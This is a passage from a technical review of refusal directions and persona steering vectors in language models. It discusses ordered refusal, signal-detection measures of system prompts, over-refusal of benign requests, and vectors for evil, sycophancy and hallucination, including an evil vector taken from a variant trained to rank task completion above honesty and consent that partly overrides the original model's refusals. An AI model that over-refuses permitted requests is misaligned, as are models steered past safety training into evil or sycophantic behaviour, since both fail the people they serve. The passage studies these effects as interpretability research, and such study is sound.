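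They created this situation with a system prompt that told the model to respond to any request with "I can't fulfill that request". Gemma models have no system prompt, so they put the order at the start of the user's message instead. A model given this order refuses to name the three primary colors, just as it refuses to help with a crime.

In one version, they used the order both when building the candidate vectors and when choosing among them. In the other, they built the vectors from normal data and used the order only when choosing. They then tested the chosen vectors without the order, by adding each to the model's activations on 512 harmless requests and searching the replies for typical refusal phrases.

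| Model | Share of harmless requests refused: direction built under the order | Share of harmless requests refused: direction built from normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.01 | 0.63 |

Using the order only for the choice made little difference. With no order at any stage, the rates in the last column change by at most 0.06.

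It would be easy to read the first column of results as the performance of an ordered refusal direction, but it is something else. Let $O$ be whatever an order adds to the activation apart from the refusal itself. Measured from a harmless request without an order, the four situations are

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| No order | $0$ | $H + R$ |
| Order to refuse | $R + O$ | $H + R + O$ |

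The normal contrast subtracts along the upper row and gives $H + R$. The contrast under the order subtracts along the lower row and gives only $H$. $R$ and $O$ cancel because the model refused both kinds of request and was under the same order in both. The method of Siu and colleagues therefore separated harmful requests from harmless ones, although they conclude that refusal "remains linearly separable" when every reply is a refusal.

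In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the distinction doesn't affect the reply, and adding this difference to the activations for a harmless request usually makes the model refuse. This agrees with the finding that steering with harmfulness alone can cause refusal. However, some of $R$ may remain after the subtraction if a harmful request triggers the model's ordinary refusal on top of the ordered one.

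The Qwen results are harder to interpret. When the system prompt dictates the reply, the model can produce it without assessing the request, so the harmfulness signal may be weak. Vector length could also explain the results, because Siu and colleagues add each vector at its natural length, and a vector that has lost $R$ will usually be shorter and steer the model less. Rescaling both vectors to the same length, as Tan and colleagues did when comparing prompt settings, would show which explanation is right. The choice of layer can't explain the collapse in Qwen2.5-72B, because both of its vectors came from layer 58 and the same token. In the other three models, the layer or the token differed between the two versions, which may account for part of the gap.

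### The missing contrast

To get a direction for ordered refusal, the researcher subtracts down the left column of the table. The model is asked for the three primary colors twice, once with the order to refuse and once without it. The question is harmless both times, so $H$ cancels and the difference is $R + O$.

One could then test this vector in the same ways as the spontaneous one. The first test is whether adding it to a harmless request, without any order to refuse, causes a refusal. The second is whether it separates, without further adjustment, the harmful requests that a model refuses from the harmless ones that it answers. Its cosine with the spontaneous vector would be less informative. If $H$, $R$ and $O$ were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $H + R$ and $R + O$ would be 0.5 even though both contain the same refusal component.

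Siu and colleagues ran the same harmless training requests with and without the order, so they must have had the necessary activations, but they do not report the difference. Their four conditions would also allow an estimate of $R$ alone, by subtracting the lower-row contrast from the upper-row one, if the components add as they do in the table.

Their instruction would not have been ideal for this purpose, because it dictated the exact words of the reply. A model can obey it by copying a sentence, and copying a sentence about being unable to help may differ internally from declining to help. An instruction to decline in the model's own words would be closer to ordinary refusal. A second instruction, to answer every question with a fixed, irrelevant sentence, would provide a control for $O$.

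### Response bias and discriminability

Without a direct measurement, behavior gives some indication of what an instruction to refuse changes. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed two hypotheses for why safety prompts make models refuse harmful requests more often. The prompt might help a model recognize harm it would otherwise miss, or the model might already recognize the harm and the prompt might only make it more likely to refuse.

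Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers. Let $h$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses (hits) and $f$ the share of safe requests that it refuses (false alarms), and let $z$ convert a share into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(h) + z(f)\right]$$

Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well refusals track the difference between unsafe and safe requests. Braun and colleagues applied this index to activations, but here it is calculated from behavior. The criterion, $c$, measures response bias, the general tendency to refuse, and a lower value means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Both measures assume that each request produces some internal signal of harm and that the model refuses when the signal passes a threshold.

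Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. Two different system prompts both raise the first figure to 93%.

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Prompt 1 | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |

Prompt 1 only lowers the model's threshold for refusing, so the model refuses more safe and unsafe requests alike, whereas prompt 2 makes it better at telling the two apart. Someone who tested only unsafe requests would rate the prompts equally.

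Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this analysis to 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague statement to explicit conditions with a rule for doubtful cases, and each level had three wordings. They tested ten open models on 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, under every prompt, but tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests.

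Prompt family had a much larger effect on bias ($c$) than on discriminability ($d'$). It accounted for 28.6% of the variation in $c$ that the other factors left unexplained, and 8.0% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. The average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that prioritize refusal and 0.553 with prompts that prioritize answering, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Discriminability was highest with prompts that prioritize answering (2.46) and lowest with prompts that prioritize evidence (2.25).

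A model with a $d'$ of 2.4 would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the first criterion. At the second, those rates would be about 74% and 4%. The change is real but modest. Some of the refusal prompts were mild, and the vague ones contained only instructions like "Be safety-first when responding."

Clearer prompts changed the bias further, lowering average $c$ from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with those that included a rule for doubtful cases. Discriminability did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

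Several design choices affect what these figures mean. Gupta and Tanwisuth left the condition with no system prompt out of their statistical tests, so the results only compare instructions with one another. They counted only explicit refusals, so a model that responded to a dangerous request with a safe alternative or a clarifying question was scored as not refusing. A prompt that encouraged such replies would therefore appear to reduce discriminability. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies. On 105 replies from the commercial models, the final labels agreed with those of one human rater 68.6% of the time, and most disagreements were over safe alternatives. The main result held in a repeat analysis that used the same 28 requests for every model, although the $d'$ values changed.

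*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested safety system prompts on models that answer questions about images. The prompts increased refusal of benign requests, to 43.7% for one model on one benchmark, but brought only limited and inconsistent gains on harmful requests. They seem to have made the models readier to refuse in general, and may have made them worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

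By contrast, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a system prompt substantially improved safety in all three models it tested, with varying effects on benign requests. In these tests, the harmful purpose became apparent only when the model combined fragments scattered through a long text, and the prompt instructed the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information. Unlike an instruction to refuse, this prompt directs the model to look for harm it would otherwise miss. That could well improve discriminability, particularly in a model whose refusals of benign requests did not rise.

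### What a change in bias suggests about a direction

A simple threshold rule connects these behavioral results with directions. Suppose a model refuses request $x$ when $w \cdot a(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, where $a(x)$ is the activation and $w$ is the direction that later layers use to determine refusal. If a system prompt adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activation of every request, every score rises by $w \cdot \delta$, like the offset that caused errors in the persona probes of Jain and colleagues. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $w \cdot \delta$ for both safe and unsafe requests, so $c$ falls and $d'$ stays the same. Steering also adds a fixed vector to every request's activation, so it has the same effect.

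If an instruction to refuse mostly changes bias, it may therefore act much like a steering vector. Contrasting prompts with and without the instruction would recover $\delta$, and adding $\delta$ to a model without the instruction should make it refuse more. But $\delta$ might be a poor reading vector, because it would separate prompts by whether they contain the instruction and not necessarily by whether the request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues' vector contains the distinction between harmful and harmless requests because they computed it by contrasting the two.

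All this is inferred from behavior, since Gupta and Tanwisuth recorded no activations, and several internal changes would produce the same shift in $c$. The instruction might make every request seem somewhat more harmful, in which case $\delta$ would lie partly along $H$. It might instead leave how harmful requests seem unchanged but make the later layers more likely to produce a refusal, in which case $\delta$ would lie along $R$. Or it might use a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary refusal. Each possibility would give a different cosine with the spontaneous direction, but a behavioral test can't distinguish them. Their prompts also asked the model to refuse only unsafe requests. An order to refuse everything, like the one in COSMIC, makes the difference between safe and unsafe requests irrelevant and might give yet another direction.

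### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons other than harm, so directions from different kinds of refusal can be compared without ordering the model to refuse. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others contain requests that the model can't fulfill, that treat it as a human being, that are incomplete, or that have no determinate answer. The last category contains harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. Each direction is a difference of means between 32 prompts from the category and 32 benign ones.

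In Gemma, the cosines between the directions for different refusal categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has no single universal direction.

These cosines should be compared with about 0.5 rather than zero, because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts and so had the same average subtracted. If the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and benign requests are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the benign point to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. A typical value of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore expected if two kinds of refused request differ from each other about as much as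 each differs from a benign request. Values in this range support the claim that the directions are distinct, and by themselves give little reason to think that the directions share a refusal component.

Steering with the vectors gives better evidence for a shared component. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 vectors to the same model at the same strength and measured refusal on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The table shows results for five of them.

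| Category that the direction came from | Gemma 2 9B: harmful / benign refused | Llama 3 8B: harmful / benign refused | Qwen 7B: harmful / benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| No determinate answer | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
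| Incomplete request | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

A vector made from questions that wrongly assume the model has a body makes the model refuse harmful requests nearly as well as a vector made from harmful requests does. The two vectors are dissimilar but have similar steering effects, as did the vectors from Braun and colleagues' different prompt formats. Refusal of benign prompts rose along with refusal of harmful ones, as the simple model of a fixed vector predicts.

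The directions look somewhat more similar than they are, because at these strengths most of the rates are near 100%, where differences can't show. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found the same trade-off, though the categories unrelated to safety approached saturation slightly more gradually. The direction from incomplete requests is an exception in two models. In Qwen it had almost no effect, because the unsteered model already refused 50% of both kinds of prompt.

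That starting point comes from the test set, which contains equal numbers of harmful prompts that the model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, benign prompts that it refused and benign prompts that it answered. The unsteered model's $d'$ on this set is therefore zero. The test can show that steering increases refusal in general, but not whether some directions damage the model's ability to tell harmful from benign requests more than others do.

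The directions differed more clearly in the wording of the refusals, which a binary count of refusals doesn't measure. The direction from humanizing requests led the model to emphasize that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests led to terse expressions of confusion. Directions from requests for advice or for help with crimes led to moral judgments and professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how distinct vectors could act alike. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. For each category, they looked for features that were active more often on requests the model refused than on benign requests it answered. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The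 less widely shared features matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers or short replies saying that the model doesn't understand.

Steering with the average of a category's top ten features again raised refusal of harmful and benign prompts together, and random features had a much weaker effect. Joad and colleagues also rebuilt each category's direction from its own top features, with cosines typically between 0.85 and 0.97. They take this as further evidence of shared structure, but each direction could be rebuilt well from its own features even if no two categories had a feature in common. The relevant evidence for shared structure is that the core features recur across categories. Joad and colleagues found this in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

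### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

The 11 categories differ in subject matter as well as in the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, removed most of the difference in subject matter by writing their requests in sets of four. One request in each set should be refused because the model can't know the answer, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist. Another has nearly the same wording but should be refused for safety or privacy reasons, because the target is real and sensitive. The other two are controls, which are versions of these requests with a small edit that makes them answerable.

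They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the 213 sets on which all six models refused both requests and answered both controls. This confirms that the groups differ in actual behavior, but it also restricts the results to clear cases.

Each direction is the average difference between the refused requests and their own controls, measured at the last token of the prompt. Across the six models, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where the similarity was highest. The pattern was similar in two more recent models and with a second set of matched requests.

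This is better evidence of a shared component than the cosines between the 11 categories, because each direction has its own controls. The controls within a set resemble each other, which brings back some of the triangle effect, but that effect alone would give a cosine of about 0.5. The design also helps with the original confound, because knowledge refusals contain $R$ and something for unanswerable questions, while safety refusals contain $R$ and $H$. The part they share is a better candidate for refusal itself than any direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. It may still include some general quality of suspicious requests, since asking for a fictional person's phone number looks much like asking for a real person's.

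Son and colleagues then split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a total of 1, and they describe it as dominant. But these figures follow directly from the cosine and add no information. For two vectors of length 1, the common part always has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos(u,v)}{2}}$$

which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for a cosine of 0.79. Two perpendicular vectors, which share nothing, would have a common part of 0.71. A separate test with probes is more informative. A probe for the common part exceeded its baseline from shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUC, and a probe for the part specific to one kind of refusal exceeded its own by about 0.11.

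Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around, a difference that cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. Probes trained on safety refusals were right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, while probes trained on knowledge refusals were right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. When tested on the type of refusal they were trained on, the knowledge probes were more accurate, at about 95% or 96% compared with 82% to 86% for the safety probes.

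Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge requests may contain an easier cue. If invented names or documents produce a distinctive activation, the probes may have learned mainly to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help classify requests about real, sensitive targets. The threshold could also explain the low accuracy, as it did for the persona probes. An AUC for the transfer would show whether the knowledge probes rank safety refusals better than their accuracy suggests.

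The two kinds of refusal diverge most sharply in the last layers. Son and colleagues took the part of the knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share and projected both contrasts onto it across the network's layers. The projections stayed close to zero until near the end, then grew with opposite signs. Activations tend to get larger in later layers, and the projections weren't corrected for this, so size alone may explain some of the late growth, but it can't explain the opposite signs.

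When they translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary, the common direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret" and disfavored "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". They describe the model as first committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds, which fits the shared core and the stylistic tail that Joad and colleagues found.

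Steering gave the account some support. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse control questions they had answered before. The effect was large in the further-trained Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. Adding only the specific part changed the stated reason. In a matched pair of requests, the knowledge part made the model write more about lacking information, and the safety part made it write more about rules and harm. The evidence for this change consists of example replies. Researchers could count how often the reason changes if they labeled refusals for lack of evidence, refusals for safety and generic refusals separately, as *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does.

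The same design could test refusals that the model is ordered to make. Each set of four would need a fifth item, which repeats one of the answerable controls and adds an instruction to decline it. If the model commits to an ordered refusal in the same way as to the others, the contrast between this item and its control should contain the component shared by the knowledge and safety directions, and differ from both mainly in the last layers. If the model only copies what it was told to write, that component could be small or absent.

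## Trait vectors made from system prompts

Researchers usually make personality trait vectors by contrasting opposite instructions, a comparison that is missing for refusal. They instruct a model to be rude, then to be polite, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The resulting vectors can steer models that have received no such instruction, and so can vectors made from descriptions of a character. There is much less evidence that they can read a trait that appears without instruction, because the usual reading test also relies on instructed behavior.

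### From an order to a vector

Most studies follow the pipeline from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) applied it to seven traits, including impoliteness. One of the impoliteness prompts is "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy", and the opposing prompts tell the model to be polite. Each set has five prompts, and the model answers the same 20 questions under both sets.

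GPT-4.1-mini then scores every response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A response to the rude prompts survives if it gets at least 50 on both. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, apply the mirror rule to the other side and keep a response only if its trait score is below 50. Each surviving response $r$, with $n_r$ tokens, gives one averaged activation:

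$$\bar a(r) = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r} a_i(r)$$

A long response therefore counts no more than a short one. The trait vector is the mean of $\bar a(r)$ over the surviving rude responses minus its mean over the surviving polite ones.

Because both sides carry an order, the general effect of being under orders should cancel. The content of the order does not cancel. While the model writes a rude response, it can still attend to the words "direct and blunt", and no polite response has those words in its context. Let $t$ be whatever goes with a rude response, and $o$ whatever the order to be rude adds apart from the response. Measured from a polite response under an order to be polite, the four possible cases are

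| | Rude response | Polite response |
|---|---|---|
| Order to be rude | $t + o$ | $o$ |
| Order to be polite | $t$ | $0$ |

The judge keeps the upper left and lower right cells, whose difference is $t + o$. If the model always obeyed the order to be polite but obeyed the order to be rude only half the time, the difference without the judge would be $0.5t + o$, so filtering would double the trait component. Filtering also removes incoherent text and refusals to play the part, but it does not change $o$.

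Filtering also discards the responses that could separate the two components. Subtracting the disobedient polite responses in the upper right cell from the rude ones beside them would give $t$ alone, because both groups received the same instruction. Buchan's sycophancy direction came from a similar contrast, using one fixed prompt and sorting the answers afterwards. For traits that a model always shows when asked, the upper right cell may be nearly empty.

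Filtering can also have the smaller side effect of leaving the two groups with different questions. The groups start with the same questions, but the judge can drop a response from one and keep its counterpart in the other. For example, if the model isn't rude to grieving users even when instructed to be, questions about grief remain only in the polite group.

### Reading a trait that a prompt orders

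Researchers can test whether a trait vector detects a trait that another system prompt instructs the model to show, whether it steers a model that has no trait prompt, or whether it detects a trait that appears without instruction. The first test is the easiest to pass.

Karny and colleagues used this method to validate an interface that shows people how a chatbot they are designing will behave. They extracted vectors for eight traits from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using five pairs of prompts, 40 questions and 400 responses per trait. For empathy, the positive prompt calls for deep understanding and the negative one for detachment. Claude Haiku, which had written the earlier prompts, then wrote new system prompts that called for each trait at one of five strengths, with five prompts per strength. Karny and colleagues projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto the trait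 vector and regressed this score on the strength. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the strength accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

This test is partly circular. The vector separates responses written under opposite instructions, and the regression checks whether it also separates strong instructions from weak ones, with both sets written by the same language model. The reading is taken at the end of the system prompt, before the model has responded, so the test involves no behavior and a vector containing only $o$ could do well on it.

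The test is only partly circular. The vector comes from response tokens and the readings from prompt tokens, so something must carry over between them, and the graded prompts were new. Still, the regression shows only that the vector measures how strongly a prompt calls for a trait. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest average $R^2$ on these same prompts, which probably raised the figures a little.

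Two further observations suggest that the score depends on how the prompt is written. Shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues attribute the length effect to noise from averaging over more tokens, but the score uses only the last token.

The low figure for hallucination would make sense if following an instruction to show a trait differs from having the trait. A model can be warmer when instructed, but it can't easily be more mistaken, because when it invents a fact on instruction, it represents the fact as false. Karny and colleagues offer a related explanation, that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently.

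### Steering a model that has no trait prompt

Steering avoids most of this circularity, because the instruction is absent when the model answers. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for both poles of each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They added the vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it answered questions that they had not used to extract the vectors. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Six of the ten poles show the range of results.

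| Trait | Vector subtracted (−1) | Unsteered | Vector added (+1) | Vector added (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Subtracting each trait's vector lowers calm by 41 points and dependability by 25, so these vectors do control their traits. Adding them has little visible effect because the starting scores leave no room to rise. Self-interest has plenty of room to rise but hardly does when its vector is added, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

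Vectors for opposite traits had strongly negative cosines, as expected. The vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a positive cosine, which Feng and colleagues trace to text in which anxious people are also inattentive. The positive cosine could also come from how the vectors are made. The unsteered model is calm and dependable, so the prompts for nervousness and carelessness both instruct it to depart from its usual manner, while the opposing prompts instruct it to behave roughly as it already does. Any component that represents departing from the usual manner would then appear in both vectors, even if the training text didn't link anxiety with inattention.

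In this recipe, a language model also writes the prompts, questions and scoring rubric, so the vector depends on how that model describes the trait. Feng and colleagues examine how robust their vectors are to the choice of model. Such robustness matters for reproducibility, but it can't show whether a vector represents the trait or the instruction to display it, because the prompts are instructions whichever model writes them.

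Trait vectors can also affect tasks that the extraction questions didn't cover. Wu and Henriksson steered models and had them grade short answers to school exam questions. Steering toward evil or impoliteness made the grading harsher, and steering toward goodness or optimism made it more lenient. In two Qwen models the shifts were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering away from evil raised the average grade by 0.23. Nobody had told the models to be strict or lenient, so the vectors must affect more than how the models phrase things.

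Some of the effects, however, seem to come from disrupting the model in general rather than from the trait. When Wu and Henriksson had the steered models write the answers instead, steering Qwen3-4B toward any of the seven opposite traits lowered answer quality. "Serious" and "factual" were among the most damaging, although neither should hurt a science answer. They used the raw vectors at one fixed multiplier, and a comparison with random vectors of the same lengths would show how much of the damage is due to the trait. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant change in quality.

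### Uneven prompts and constant vectors

A trait vector comes from prompts, but it doesn't act on a model as a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the difference directly. They had a model write a response $r$ under a system prompt $p^+$ that ordered a trait, then ran the same words through the model again without that prompt, $p^0$. The text is identical in both runs, so the change at token $i$ comes from the prompt alone:

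$$\Delta_i = a_i(p^+, r) - a_i(p^0, r)$$

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, $\Delta_i$ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a constant vector adds the same amount at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared other kinds of steering with the prompt by relative error, which is the length of the difference between the steering's change and the prompt's change, $\Delta_i$, divided by the length of $\Delta_i$. A model without steering has an error of 1. For example, if the prompt pushes 2 tokens out of 10 by 5 units and the other 8 by 0.25, all along one direction, the average push is 1.2. A constant vector of length 1.2 along that direction gives the same total push, but its error is 0.76 on the two strong tokens and 3.8 on the rest. The average error is about 3.2, so the vector imitates the prompt less well than no steering does. In the experiment,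 steering at a single layer also had an error above 1 at that layer. The error fell below 1 in later layers, and Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly corrects the push there.

They then trained steering to reproduce the prompt's effect. The strength at each token depends on the activation there,

$$a_i \;\mapsto\; a_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot a_i + b)\; z$$

where training sets the direction $z$, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\alpha$ is an overall multiplier. The table gives average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method's multiplier set so that its text is as coherent as under prompting.

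| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt that orders the trait | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

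Heyman and Vandeputte emphasize steering strength that varies by token. At a single layer, varying the strength helped in all three models, but training the constant vector helped more in two of them. With steering at every layer, constant vectors did about as well as varying ones. A prompt's effect does vary by token, but a method doesn't have to copy that variation to be as effective.

The ordinary trait vector does badly in this comparison, but Feng and colleagues' vectors outscored two prompting methods on a personality benchmark, averaging 9.60 against 9.43 for the better prompting method. The two studies tested different traits and treated coherence differently. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, the difference-of-means vector's score in Qwen rises from 34.8 to 74.8. Bas and Novak's high trait scores for steering also came with a large loss of coherence.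 How well a trait vector replaces its own prompt therefore depends a good deal on how much loss of coherence one accepts.

Running the same words with and without the prompt also allows a cleaner account of what a trait vector contains. Write $h(p, r)$ for the average activation over response $r$ after prompt $p$, and let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be a rude and a polite response, written under prompts $p^+$ and $p^-$. Then

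$$h(p^+\!, r^+) - h(p^-\!, r^-) = \underbrace{h(p^0\!, r^+) - h(p^0\!, r^-)}_{\text{words}} + \underbrace{\left[h(p^+\!, r^+) - h(p^0\!, r^+)\right] - \left[h(p^-\!, r^-) - h(p^0\!, r^-)\right]}_{\text{orders}}$$

The part of the vector that comes from the responses' wording is a supplied-answer contrast, because the model processes finished responses without a preceding instruction. The part that comes from the instructions is the average of $\Delta_i$ on the rude side minus the average on the polite side. Computing both parts would take one extra forward pass per response, and each could then be used for steering separately.

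The wording of an instruction also affects the model's activations. As a baseline, Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations under different instructions for the same trait. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, their best-trained steering was closer to a prompt's effect on activations from layer 10 onward than another instruction with the same meaning was. Averaging over five wordings, as the recipe does, is therefore a sensible precaution.

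### Default character in a 53-trait audit

If trait vectors measured character, they could be used to find out what a model is like when it hasn't been told what character to adopt. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) comes closest to such a survey. It covers 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, from four domains: a clinician's manner, general style and personality, primary school teaching, and work as an autonomous agent.

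For each trait, they measured the average score of unsteered responses on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average gain from adding the trait's vector at the highest multiplier. They called a trait natural if the unsteered score was at least 70 and the gain was at most 10, and steerable if the score was below 70 and the gain was at least 10. They called it intractable if a low score hardly rose or if the recipe produced no vector.

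| Domain (number of traits) | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and no vector for evil |
| Teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Both models were empathetic, trustworthy and patient by default, and showed every trait in the agent domain. Exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy scored low without steering and rose strongly with it. Impoliteness was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six that appeared by default. None of the ten undesirable traits appeared by default in either model. Zeng and colleagues conclude that defaults follow the norms of training and that steering mainly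 amplifies departures from them.

The finding about defaults is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the vectors, because the natural label is based on a judge's scores for unsteered responses. Zeng and colleagues propose a screen that saves compute by skipping the steering and looking mainly at the unsteered score. It matched the full labels for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Much of this agreement is built in, because the screen and the full procedure use the same cutoff of 70.

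The claim that steering barely affects defaults is less well supported. A trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points, and Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically test negative multipliers. Feng and colleagues' results for calm and dependability suggest that negative multipliers would have changed the scores of many natural traits. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test random vectors, so some of the gains in traits such as exaggeration could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

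The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models being tested, so it graded its own responses. Its results were similar to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, but that check used responses from a third model. In the agent domain, a typical question describes a colleague who has stopped work over an ambiguous instruction and asks how the model would proceed. A high score there means that the model describes itself as resourceful, but doesn't show that it is.

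The evil trait in gpt-oss-20b is the best example of why a missing vector is poor evidence about a model's character. The model refused to write evil responses when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left no evil responses for the subtraction. Zeng and colleagues then ran the recipe on a version of the model that someone else had trained to put completing a task above honesty and consent. That version complied, and its evil scores averaged 56 under the positive prompts and 4 under the negative ones. Adding its vector to the original model raised evil scores to as much as 62, though responses varied enormously. When the original model still refused, it often did so partway through its written reasoning, after detecting that the reasoning was leading to an evil response.

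So the original model had a usable direction for evil, but system prompts didn't produce a vector for it because the model refused to follow them. The refusal itself seems to depend on details, since Wu and Henriksson also made an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b directly from the model's own responses to prompts that asked for "evil intentions". The number of responses that passed each judge would probably explain the discrepancy.

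Natural traits were robust when Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once. They tested all 171 pairs of the general traits in Qwen. In 40 pairs, both traits scored well below what each vector achieved alone, and all 40 combined two steerable traits. However, Qwen shows natural traits largely without their vectors, so interference between vectors can weaken those traits less.

### Characters described in the third person

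Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, made trait vectors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model only learns to predict text. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions can still continue a story, so they used story continuations to make the vectors. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released copies from many points in training.

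They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character, such as "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", and the question with a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbor's wallet. In the contrasting description, Alex was harmless. A judge again kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended character. This filtering mattered more than usual because the earliest copies of the model could barely write. They made vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

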